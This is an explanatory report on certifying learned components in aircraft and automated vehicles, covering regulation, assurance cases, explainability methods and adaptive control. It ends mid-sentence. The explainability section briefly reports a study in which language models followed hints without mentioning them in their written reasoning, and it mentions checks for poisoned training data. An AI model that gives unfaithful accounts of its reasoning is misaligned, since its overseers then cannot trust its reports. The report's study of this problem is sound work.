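EASA's concept papers show applicants what it is likely to ask for. NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment, is the first step towards turning that guidance into rules. EASA drafted it in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. The notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics in general terms. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace, is to apply these general provisions to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond.

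EASA's Proposed Issue 03 (2026) extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It is also the first of these documents to cover operations with no person present, such as a drone delivering parcels by itself.

The industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, comes from a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE set up in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft. The new target is the end of December, with supporting material and worked use cases to follow in June 2027. The standard leaves out security and human factors.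 The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, so publication would not make it possible to certify a network for a flight-critical role.

The FAA prefers to learn from real applications before it writes general rules. It settles new questions in "issue papers", which record how a particular applicant can show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for Collins Aerospace, whose small neural network suggests the best cruising altitude. The function is level D because the pilot can ignore the suggestion. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved the issue paper on how such evidence could meet the rules.

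Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify machine learning, but their example supports this only for low-stakes advice. The equipment still has to go through an issue paper, which settles the method for showing compliance.

The FAA objects that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for the deployed model and then show that it meets them. The requirements would cover the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its design domain, the likely size of its errors, the confidence one can have in an output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Checking the finished model is useful because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But error rates are unreliable if the test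 data are poor, and inspectors can judge the data only if they know how the developers collected and labelled them.

### Approval of automated cars

In Europe and many countries elsewhere, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, applies this to systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It first covered speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The manufacturer has to meet set limits, such as minimum following distances, and assessors also audit its safety analysis. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that gives the manufacturer's safety case a central role.

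In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the government can order a recall later. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed national oversight of automated vehicles, but participation would be voluntary, so a manufacturer with weak evidence could choose not to apply.

### Trying out the guidance

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to approve the first learned components by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work does not mention any approvals. Most of the public evidence about how the guidance works therefore comes from researchers who applied it to their own prototypes.

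Luettig and colleagues did this with ADIMA, their lamp-recognition system. It measures the voltage across a connected device at several currents. An autoencoder network reconstructs these measurements and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor, which suggests that the device is unfamiliar. A second network then identifies the lamp's colour. The researchers collected 1,600 sets of measurements from 80 lamps in four colours.

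The colour network made no errors on the training and validation data, but it always assigned a lamp colour to electric motors and empty sockets, usually with 100 per cent confidence. The autoencoder detected these cases, which the colour network alone would have misclassified. The autoencoder did less well at classifying wear, labelling 14 per cent of new lamps as aged and 16.5 per cent of aged lamps as new.

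The researchers called both rates acceptable. Lamps vary in manufacture, so some new ones may really have a shorter life, and aged lamps still work. The researchers' own requirement for judging a lamp's health allowed about 5 per cent false alarms and less than 1 per cent missed faults. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because an aged lamp hasn't failed, but a certifier would probably want the difference resolved before giving approval.

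Luettig and colleagues then compared their work with EASA's objectives. It did not cover thirteen objectives or parts of objectives, though seven of those do not apply at level D. They excluded all the requirements on human factors, explainability and ethics because ADIMA has no contact with the crew. They also applied guidance for AI Levels 1 and 2 to a system they had placed at Level 3B. Their conclusion that they had met key objectives is fair, but they did not test the parts of the guidance that concern people.

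They also wrote an argument based on the Overarching Properties for the emergency-lighting version, which needs level A, but could not resolve several defeaters. They could not show that they had listed every relevant operating condition or every device that someone might plug in, and they had no accepted measure of whether they had enough test data. These gaps mattered in one of their own tests, where a different type of green lamp was accidentally included in the temperature measurements. The lamp behaved electrically like a blue one, so the colour network misidentified it and the autoencoder raised no alarm.

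*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) considers three uses for a camera system that reads airport signs. The system would need level D as an aid on a pilot's tablet, level C as a safety monitor, and level B or A as part of the aircraft's automatic control. The network could be nearly the same in each use, but its mistakes do more harm when people rely on it more.

For level C, the researchers used two different networks that check each other and special controls on the data. Conventional aviation standards accept this kind of redundancy, but two networks trained on similar data may fail on the same images. EASA might also object if the argument relied on each network needing less assurance than the whole system. The paper's title calls the system "certifiable", which is the researchers' own assessment, not an authority's decision.

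*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of practitioners conducted between April and June 2019, six years before publication. Of the 41 who answered a question about whether their systems had been certified, 24 per cent said yes. Some respondents counted compliance with an internal company standard, which involves no outside authority. The result suggests that most autonomous systems at the time operated without formal approval, but it is poor evidence about learned components, because only 12 per cent of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning.

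### The choice between rules and arguments

Fixed rules make approval more predictable. A company can estimate the cost before it starts, and two inspectors should reach similar conclusions about the same records. Rules also make it easier for one country to accept another's decisions. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA adopt different rules, the cost of certifying everything twice could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

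Rules work best when engineers already know which steps prevent accidents, and with neural networks they mostly don't. Even for conventional software, Holloway and Graydon struggled to reconstruct why the evidence that DO-178C requires should make software safe. If a similar standard for networks required the wrong evidence, companies could comply fully and still have unsafe products. An assurance case makes the reasoning visible, so reviewers can challenge it. Developers can also add new kinds of evidence to it, such as a proof or an exhaustive check, without waiting for a committee to revise a standard.

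People may write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard behind the fire. Gohar and colleagues similarly warn that a company could create false confidence by listing defeaters (objections to the case) that are easy to answer.

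The two approaches can be combined. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier research in which the assurance case for a collision-avoidance network linked each piece of evidence to an objective in the draft industry standard. The objectives list what developers must cover, and developers use the argument to explain why meeting those objectives is enough. Applicants will need some argument in any case, because EASA asks for an "adequate" level of confidence without specifying what counts as adequate for every use.

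At levels C and D, where mistakes do limited harm, a common set of rules seems worth having even if some turn out to be unnecessary. At levels A and B there is no agreed process, so an applicant would have to persuade the authority with an argument. The authority would need people who understand neural networks well enough to find the defeaters the applicant left out.

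## Explainability: who needs reasons, and whether the reasons are correct

Suppose the parcel drone swerves, clips a balcony and falls into the street. The accident investigator wants to know what the network detected in the last few seconds, and the company's engineers want to know whether the drone would do the same again. Anyone supervising the flight needed a short explanation before the swerve, so a long one afterwards is of little use to them. The explanation given to any of these people could be clear and convincing but wrong.

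### Who needs an explanation, and when

EASA divides explainability into "development and post-operational" explainability, which developers, certifiers and investigators need, and "operational" explainability, which pilots and air traffic controllers need while they work. According to mefby, the 2026 draft keeps this division.

| Audience | When | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | During development and after faults | Which inputs drive the output, and where the model performs badly |
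| Certifier | Before approval | Evidence that the model has no hidden bias or unintended behaviour |
| Pilot or controller | Usually before or during an action | A short reason, good enough to accept or overrule the system |
| Accident investigator | After the event | A timed record of inputs, outputs and exchanges with the crew |

Investigators depend on what the system recorded. EASA asks for enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find the point where cooperation between the crew and the system failed. This may require voice recordings or pictures of what people did at their workstations. Recording has to start no later than the system itself, and an aircraft needs crash-resistant memory that keeps its data without power. Airlines and manufacturers can also use routine recordings to look for slow changes, such as inputs drifting away from the training data.

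For pilots, the timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. In an example from EASA, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew before doing so, because the aircraft will fly differently afterwards. If an emergency leaves no time to read an explanation, the explanation can wait until the emergency is over. Pilots can also learn during training how the system usually reaches its decisions, then work out the reason themselves in flight. EASA calls this "latent" explainability.

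EASA suggests adjusting the amount of detail to the user's expertise, the situation and how much the user trusts the system. Adjusting it to trust is questionable because, although users who trust a system may accept less detail, as EASA notes, those who trust it too much most need a reason to check. EASA's September 2026 paper also warns that operators may over-trust such systems.

More detail doesn't always help either. The EU project TAPAS tried out explanations with air traffic controllers for a week, on tasks that included resolving conflicts between aircraft. In a European Commission account, project member Cordero says that exhaustive explanations eventually become too complex to add value, and users then have to trust the underlying logic. When that happens, controllers have to rely on the assurance work that engineers did beforehand.

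EASA suggests ways to make explanations clear, relevant, suitably detailed and timely. It addresses their correctness in one sentence, telling the applicant to ensure their "validity", but suggests no method for doing so. Validity is probably the hardest of EASA's explanation requirements to meet.

### The levels in IEEE 7001

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes standards, has tried to make transparency measurable. Its standard 7001, which IEEE (2022) published in March of that year, sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the wider public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, gave a simplified version for robots when the standard was still a draft:

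| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action | A log in a standard format, including high-level decisions |
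| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Certifiers need at least a specification and evidence of how the developer verified and validated the system. At higher levels they may also need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests. For a learned component, this includes what the training data contain and where they came from.

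Different groups can need different levels for the same machine. Winfield and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner. It needs only level 2 for users because it has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. Investigators get level 3, a log of the robot's decisions. The designers consider a log of reasons unnecessary, partly because the robot doesn't learn.

A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a suitable user manual would be enough. Winfield and colleagues accept that claiming compliance without further detail would be misleading, and they want developers to report the level reached for every group.

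The standard defines transparency as requiring honest information, but its levels mostly concern whether a feature is present. An assessor would need a separate test to find out whether a robot's "why did you do that?" button gave false reasons. The working group debated whether investigators are better off with a raw log or an explanation, since any interpretation the system generates can introduce errors.

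### How engineers produce explanations

*Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue of explanation methods for spacecraft operators, funded by the European Space Agency. The catalogue sorts the methods by data type (tables, images, text and time series) and by four types of explanation, with separate sections for users, developers and researchers.

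The most direct approach is to use a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a sum of separate scores, although it may be less accurate on some tasks. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was among the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma. The researchers decided not to use the network because it had probably learned the same pattern in a form that nobody could read. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described this case in 2015, built a model with a separate curve for each risk factor, so that a doctor could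 find the asthma term and remove it.

When nobody can interpret a network directly, developers often use a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Kotowski and colleagues offer six ways to make these maps for networks that detect ships in radar images, so that engineers can investigate "ghost ships", detections where there is no ship.

The simplest heat maps measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributed. Take the network that keeps the drone on its route:

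steering = 1 − tanh(x) + tanh(x − 3)

When the drone is 1.5 metres to the right, the output is −0.81, a strong turn to the left. At that point the two tanh terms have equal and opposite slopes, so a slight change in position has no effect on the output. This method would therefore give the network's only input a score of zero.

Feature attribution divides the output among the inputs. Its best-known form, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a car's network gives a braking score of 0.9 when it has both radar and camera data. With radar alone the score is 0.5, with the camera alone 0.3, and with neither 0.1. What each sensor adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

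| Order | Radar adds | Camera adds |
|---|---|---|
| Radar first | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Camera first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both sensors and the score with neither. An analyst could report that radar contributed more to the decision to brake.

"Radar alone" needs a definition, because a network built for two sensors always needs data from both. Analysts usually replace the missing data with an average reading or with readings from other recordings, and the attributions depend on which they choose. The number of combinations also doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so analysts either sample the combinations or group the inputs. Kotowski and colleagues group a satellite's measurements into time windows and treat each window as one input.

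The LIME method makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation, though they hold only for inputs close to the original. Kotowski and colleagues use LIME to rank the measurements behind an alarm about a satellite. They combine it with a counterfactual, a changed input that would have led to a different output. Their tool lets engineers compare the actual signals with ones that the model would have classified as normal.

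Counterfactuals are easy to understand. A passenger can make sense of "the car would not have braked if the object had been ten metres further away". But one decision usually has many counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which to report. For example, the car might also not have braked if the object had been smaller or the light better.

An event log records steps of a decision as the system makes it, whereas the other methods reconstruct the reason for the decision. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to establish that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier movements when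 predicting her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing.

IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes the simple recorders in driverless cars for showing what went wrong but not why. But the Uber log, which contained the classifications as well as the car's movements, was enough to reveal a missing requirement without an explanation of why the network had mistaken the pedestrian for a vehicle.

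### Persuasive explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output, but people often judge an explanation by whether it matches their own reasoning. An engineer will probably find a heat map convincing if it highlights the pedestrian in a picture, because that is where a person would look.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested heat maps without needing to know the correct explanation. The test replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heat map should change. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a popular method, did change, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers had become random. Some of the maps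 closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and needs no training.

The test can show that a method is unfaithful, but passing it is weak evidence that a method is faithful, since a map may change with the weights and still be wrong.

Exact attributions can mislead as well. Suppose a second car has the same braking scores as the first with both sensors and with neither, but scores 0.6 with radar alone and 0.4 with the camera alone. Its Shapley values are again 0.5 for radar and 0.3 for the camera. If both cars brake at a score of 0.55 or more and both lose their cameras, the second will brake and the first will not, but an engineer could not predict this difference from the attributions alone.

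*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, proves a much more general result. It covers methods whose attributions add up to the total change in output, as Shapley values do, and whose attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. For most kinds of neural network, such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when an input changes. The paper also shows that running the model many times with changed inputs could work better, so an engineer who wants to know what the car does without its camera should disconnect the camera and read the score.

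Language models can describe their reasoning in words, which makes an unfaithful explanation harder to recognise. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are well out of date, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But anyone who wants to put a language model in a vehicle, as Zheng and colleagues propose, could run the same kind of test on it.

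Kotowski and colleagues compare a forecasting model's attributions before and after retraining. In their example, the original model relied on the normal parts of a satellite's signal, while the retrained one relied mainly on abnormal peaks, which they treat as a sign that somebody may have poisoned the training data. Legitimate data from an unusual month might cause a similar shift, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no real cases for calibrating this test. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the results of the researchers' separate anomaly-detection tool. Such a review can establish whether the explanations are useful, but engineers cannot tell by reading them whether they are faithful to the model.

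### What explanations do to the people who receive them

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) tested how passengers react when a car drives well but explains its driving incorrectly. They showed 232 people in the United States short driving-simulator videos of an automated car dealing with situations such as a pedestrian in the road or a flat tyre. Each person saw nine situations, each with three different explanations of identical driving. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, it correctly announced this in one version. In another, it announced that it was braking for a cyclist, and in the third, that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

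| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The researchers were surprised that confidence in the driving fell when the driving had not changed. But the participants' reaction seems reasonable, because a car that announces a cyclist when there is a pedestrian may have misread the scene, and might act on such a mistake next time. If the announcement reports what the driving software detected, it is evidence about the driving. If a separate program writes the announcements, the driving may still be sound, but passengers have no way of knowing which is the case.

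The experiment probably made the errors unusually easy to notice, because anyone can recognise a pedestrian and the participants also saw the same scene with a correct explanation. They watched videos instead of riding in a car and, with an average age of 23.6, were not typical of passengers. Kaufman and colleagues cite another study in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway.

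Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this danger in 2025 by having 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers if the model also gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. Explanations alone therefore did little to help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This task is very different from supervising a vehicle, where people have less time to check.

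Other experiments found that explanations reduce over-reliance. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes to solve with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations helped when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves, and to accept the advice without checking it when checking is nearly as much work. This suggests that the drone's supervisor would gain more from a picture with the suspected cable outlined than from a list of Shapley values, because it takes a second to see whether the outline contains a cable.

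People's preferences are also a poor guide to which explanations help them. Kaufman and colleagues describe an earlier driving study in which people drove most safely when they heard both what the car was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why.

### Does a trustworthy system have to be explainable?

Some researchers think verified performance is enough. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood, such as aspirin, because trials showed they worked. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain a medical AI system's individual decisions, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. The unfaithful heat maps and the experiments on over-reliance support this view. A wrong but convincing explanation could lead a certifier to approve a bad network or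 a pilot to follow bad advice.

Others reply that explanations can reveal problems that tests miss. In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All its training pictures of wolves had snow in the background and those of huskies didn't, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. This is good evidence that explanations can expose a wrong reason, although the researchers had planted an obvious one.

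The drone is a harder case. Suppose nearly every training picture of a cable also shows a pylon, and the network has learned to detect pylons. The company collected its test pictures in the same places, so the network misses only 0.5 per cent of the cables in them. In the city, the network misses every cable that hangs from a crane or between buildings.

Supporters of testing can reply that the company tested badly. If one cable in 20 over the city has no pylon nearby, pictures that represented the city would have shown a miss rate of about

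0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 5.5 per cent

and the network would have failed. That is correct, but the company would have had to know that pylons mattered before it could notice that its pictures were unrepresentative. Nor is the wrong reason always harmful. If the drone flew only along power lines with pylons, the network would work well, and "a pylon is in view" would be an unstated condition of its operational design domain. The danger would come when somebody extended the service to the city.

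A faithful heat map would highlight the pylons and might prompt an engineer to ask how the network handles cables with no pylons in view. An unfaithful heat map that only outlined edges would also highlight the cable, which is a thin dark line against the sky. That would be worse than having no heat map, because it would falsely reassure a reviewer who expected the network to rely on the cable.

The engineer can test this by erasing the pylons from a few hundred pictures and running the network again. Crude editing could itself disturb the network, so the engineer should also erase something irrelevant, such as a tree, for comparison. If the miss rate jumps from 0.5 to 90 per cent without the pylons but not without the trees, the network depends on pylons, whatever the heat map showed. The developers can then add the missing requirement that the network detect cables with no pylon in view,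 and collect pictures to match. The decisive evidence is a performance test, as London and Ghassemi would want, but without the explanation the engineer might not have thought to run it.

EASA's position falls between the two sides. It calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, but impractical without learning assurance, because an explanation has little value if nobody has confidence in the model's performance. It also admits that its assurance process may not make a complex network transparent enough.

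Some projects make explainability a goal in its own right. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study of a learned agent that manages aircraft in a simulation of London's airspace, and it lists explainability as the agent's assurance goal. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, set out to make AI explainable and certifiable for spacecraft, cars and trains. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN*, an account by the company that led the space case study, describes a demonstration in which a simulated spacecraft used camera images to approach a satellite. The team added sensor noise, delayed images and disturbances to the model, and the system's diagnostics detected every one. AIKO presents this as explainable AI in action, but detecting faults is what a run-time monitor does, so the demonstration is better evidence for monitoring than for explanation.

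The case for requiring explanations is strongest in accident investigation, because good test results don't show why a particular drone hit a particular cable. Even so, the drone may not need to produce a detailed explanation at the time of the collision. A frozen network's outputs are normally repeatable, so an investigator could replay the last few seconds if the drone recorded its camera images and the company kept the exact version of the network. The investigator could then erase the pylon, brighten the sky or move the cable in the images to find out which change would have prevented the collision. IEEE 7001 already specifies a log of sensor inputs at level 2 for investigators.

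## Adaptability: what happens to evidence and approval when the system changes

Suppose the drone company discovers, three months after approval, that its network misses cables hanging from cranes. Its engineers collect new pictures and have a better network ready within a week. But all their tests and proofs, and the permit, were for the old network. How much of that work still counts depends on how the company changes the drone.

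### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example on the drone | Effect on earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among fixed modes | It flies more slowly in strong wind | None, if engineers checked every mode and every switch |
| Tuning numbers within limits | It steers harder after a propeller chips | None, if the evidence covers the whole range and the tuning rule |
| Installing a retrained network | The company sends out a network trained on crane cables | Results for the old network lapse, but evidence about the monitor and airframe may survive |
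| Learning in operation | It adjusts its own network after every flight | Results may be out of date before anyone finishes collecting them |

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of fixed modes in a hypothetical robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down if radiation exceeds one threshold, and stops and waits for people to retrieve it if radiation exceeds a higher one. The controller that switches modes has only 209 states in the model, few enough for a program to check them all. The check proved that the controller never gets stuck and always responds to the same events in the same way. This proof already covers every change in the robot's behaviour during a patrol.

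The proof does not show that the modes are sensible. For example, the robot slows down partly to limit its radiation exposure, but at half speed it spends twice as long in the same radiation. Engineers also have to check the switching, because a vehicle can be stable in each of two modes and still become unstable if it keeps alternating between them.

Retraining is more disruptive because it can change the network's output for any input, but the company can test the new network before sending it out. If a drone learns in operation, the company can't test each change before it takes effect. Evidence also becomes harder to pool. If 1,000 drones each learn from their own flights, they soon have 1,000 different networks, and a failure-free hour on one is weak evidence that the others are reliable.

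### "Learned" and "learning" AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* divides this range into "learned" AI, which is under the designer's direct control, and "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. The FAA avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the internet.

The FAA wants separate assurance methods for learned AI and learning AI. Developers can assure learned AI as part of designing and validating the system, according to a roadmap passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. The FAA warns that learning AI may change for the worse after approval and weaken its "original safety profile", in a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

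The distinction between learned and learning AI depends on who controls a change, not on how large or frequent it is. A car whose manufacturer replaces its neural network every month uses learned AI, even though it may drive differently each month. A flight controller that adjusts one number within fixed limits during operation is arguably learning AI, if it counts as AI at all, yet it is much easier to assure than the car.

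### One adaptive control loop

Engineers were designing flight controllers that adjust themselves long before they put neural networks in aircraft. In a common type, model reference adaptive control, a reference model describes how the aircraft should respond to a command. The error is the difference between that response and the aircraft's actual response. A formula called the adjustment law changes the controller to reduce the error.

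Suppose the drone receives a command to turn at 10 degrees per second. The reference model here is simply that it should turn at the commanded rate, though a real one would also specify how quickly the turn builds up. The controller multiplies the command by a number, k, which is 1 for an intact drone. Then a propeller chips and the drone turns only half as fast, at 5 degrees per second, so the error is 5. At each step, the adjustment law is

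new k = old k + g × error

where g is the adaptation gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. To restore the commanded turn, k has to reach 2. The turn rate, in degrees per second, depends on g as follows:

| Step | g = 0.1 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 2.7 |

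The middle setting gets close to 10 fastest but overshoots somewhat. The highest setting overcorrects so much that the swings grow. Inalhan describes a similar trade-off in adaptive flight control in general, where a higher adaptation gain speeds up adaptation but increases the oscillation frequency.

If a mechanic replaces the propeller while k is still 2, the drone turns at 20 degrees per second, twice the commanded rate. With g at 0.1, the next correction brings it back to exactly 10. But a g of 0.25, which worked best for the damaged drone, is now dangerous because the next correction makes the drone turn at 5 degrees per second in the wrong direction, and the swings grow from there.

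Engineers want the drone to adapt because they don't know in advance how well it will respond, so they have to choose a g that works across the whole range of possible responses. For this command, the system eventually settles with any g below 0.2, whether the drone has its full turning ability, half of it or anything in between. This limit applies to the adjustment law, so it stays valid as k changes. But it also depends on the command, and a turn of 20 degrees per second would halve it.

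Inalhan's helicopter controller involves a comparable choice about the quantity that its neural network sets. A low fixed value causes rapid oscillation and a high one slows the response, so he proposed using a high value early in the adaptation and a low one afterwards.

### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect on the way down. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the adaptive controller on one of the three aircraft. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movements into a desired rate of rotation. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by a gain and used the result to move the tail surfaces. It kept raising this gain until the controls were on the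 verge of oscillating, so it was meant to normally operate close to instability.

The controller flew 65 times. It damped the aircraft's motion during re-entry better than the fixed controllers in the other two X-15s, and its designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data. At one point, half an inch of experimental coating on one side of the tail had no effect on how the aircraft handled.

On two flights, however, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large commands had masked the small signals that the controller used to detect oscillation, so it raised the gain too far. The tail then oscillated at the maximum speed its actuators allowed. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so the demand for pitch left no capacity for roll.

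The problem returned on 15 November 1967. A minute after launch, a motor in an experiment that nobody had tested for high altitude began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading and, about three minutes later, went into a spin. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin but was then upside down in a steep dive. According to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the controller began oscillating seven seconds later. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

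NASA (2015) treats the electrical fault as the initiating event in the crash and the adaptive controller as a contributor. Ground controllers saw signs of trouble but kept telling Adams that he was in good shape, and one of his main instruments had two modes that were easy to confuse. But Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from the oscillation. They think Adams would probably have prevented it if he had switched off the adaptive controller when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. The controller's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known.

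In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its controller. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, and the simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much as the real one had. They then replaced the controller with a modern adaptive design that calculates how much of the error comes from a tail surface reaching the limit of its movement, and adapts only to the rest. With this controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight.

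They conclude that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers, which is more than their evidence supports. They guessed the size and form of the fault, and their original simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. The stability proof also applies only to the faults and aircraft behaviour that their equations describe. Their simulation better supports a narrower claim, that designers now know how to avoid one of the failures that contributed to the crash.

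*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one to have killed the crew of an aircraft or spacecraft with adaptive flight control. Few crewed vehicles have had such controllers, so this record is limited evidence that they are safe. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* reports that, in later NASA flight tests, interactions between a pilot and an adaptive controller could cause oscillations.

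NASA took a more cautious approach with its Space Launch System rocket. A conventional controller with fixed gains provides most of the control. An adaptive component strengthens the controller's response if the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude, and weakens it if the component detects unwanted oscillation. NASA chose a simple algorithm that engineers could analyse with classical measures of stability. In 2013 it tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion on more than 100 trajectories.

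### Why freezing the network is not enough

Freezing the drone's network keeps its weights the same, but its performance can still get worse. The network that relied on pylons missed about 5.5 per cent of cables when one in 20 had no pylon nearby. Suppose that after a building boom, with cranes all over the city, one cable in ten has no pylon. If the network still misses 0.5 per cent of the others, its overall miss rate is

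0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.005 ≈ 10.5 per cent

Engineers call such a change in operating conditions drift. The company could retrain the network on recent pictures, but then most of its test results would be for a network no longer in use. If it keeps the old network, its paperwork remains valid, but the drone misses nearly twice as many cables as before.

### Updates that outrun the evidence

The conflict is easiest to see with a fleet of driverless cars that may have no more than one serious failure per million hours. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 cars running round the clock can show this in about 4.1 months if none of them fails. If the manufacturer updates the driving software every month, no version ever runs for long enough:

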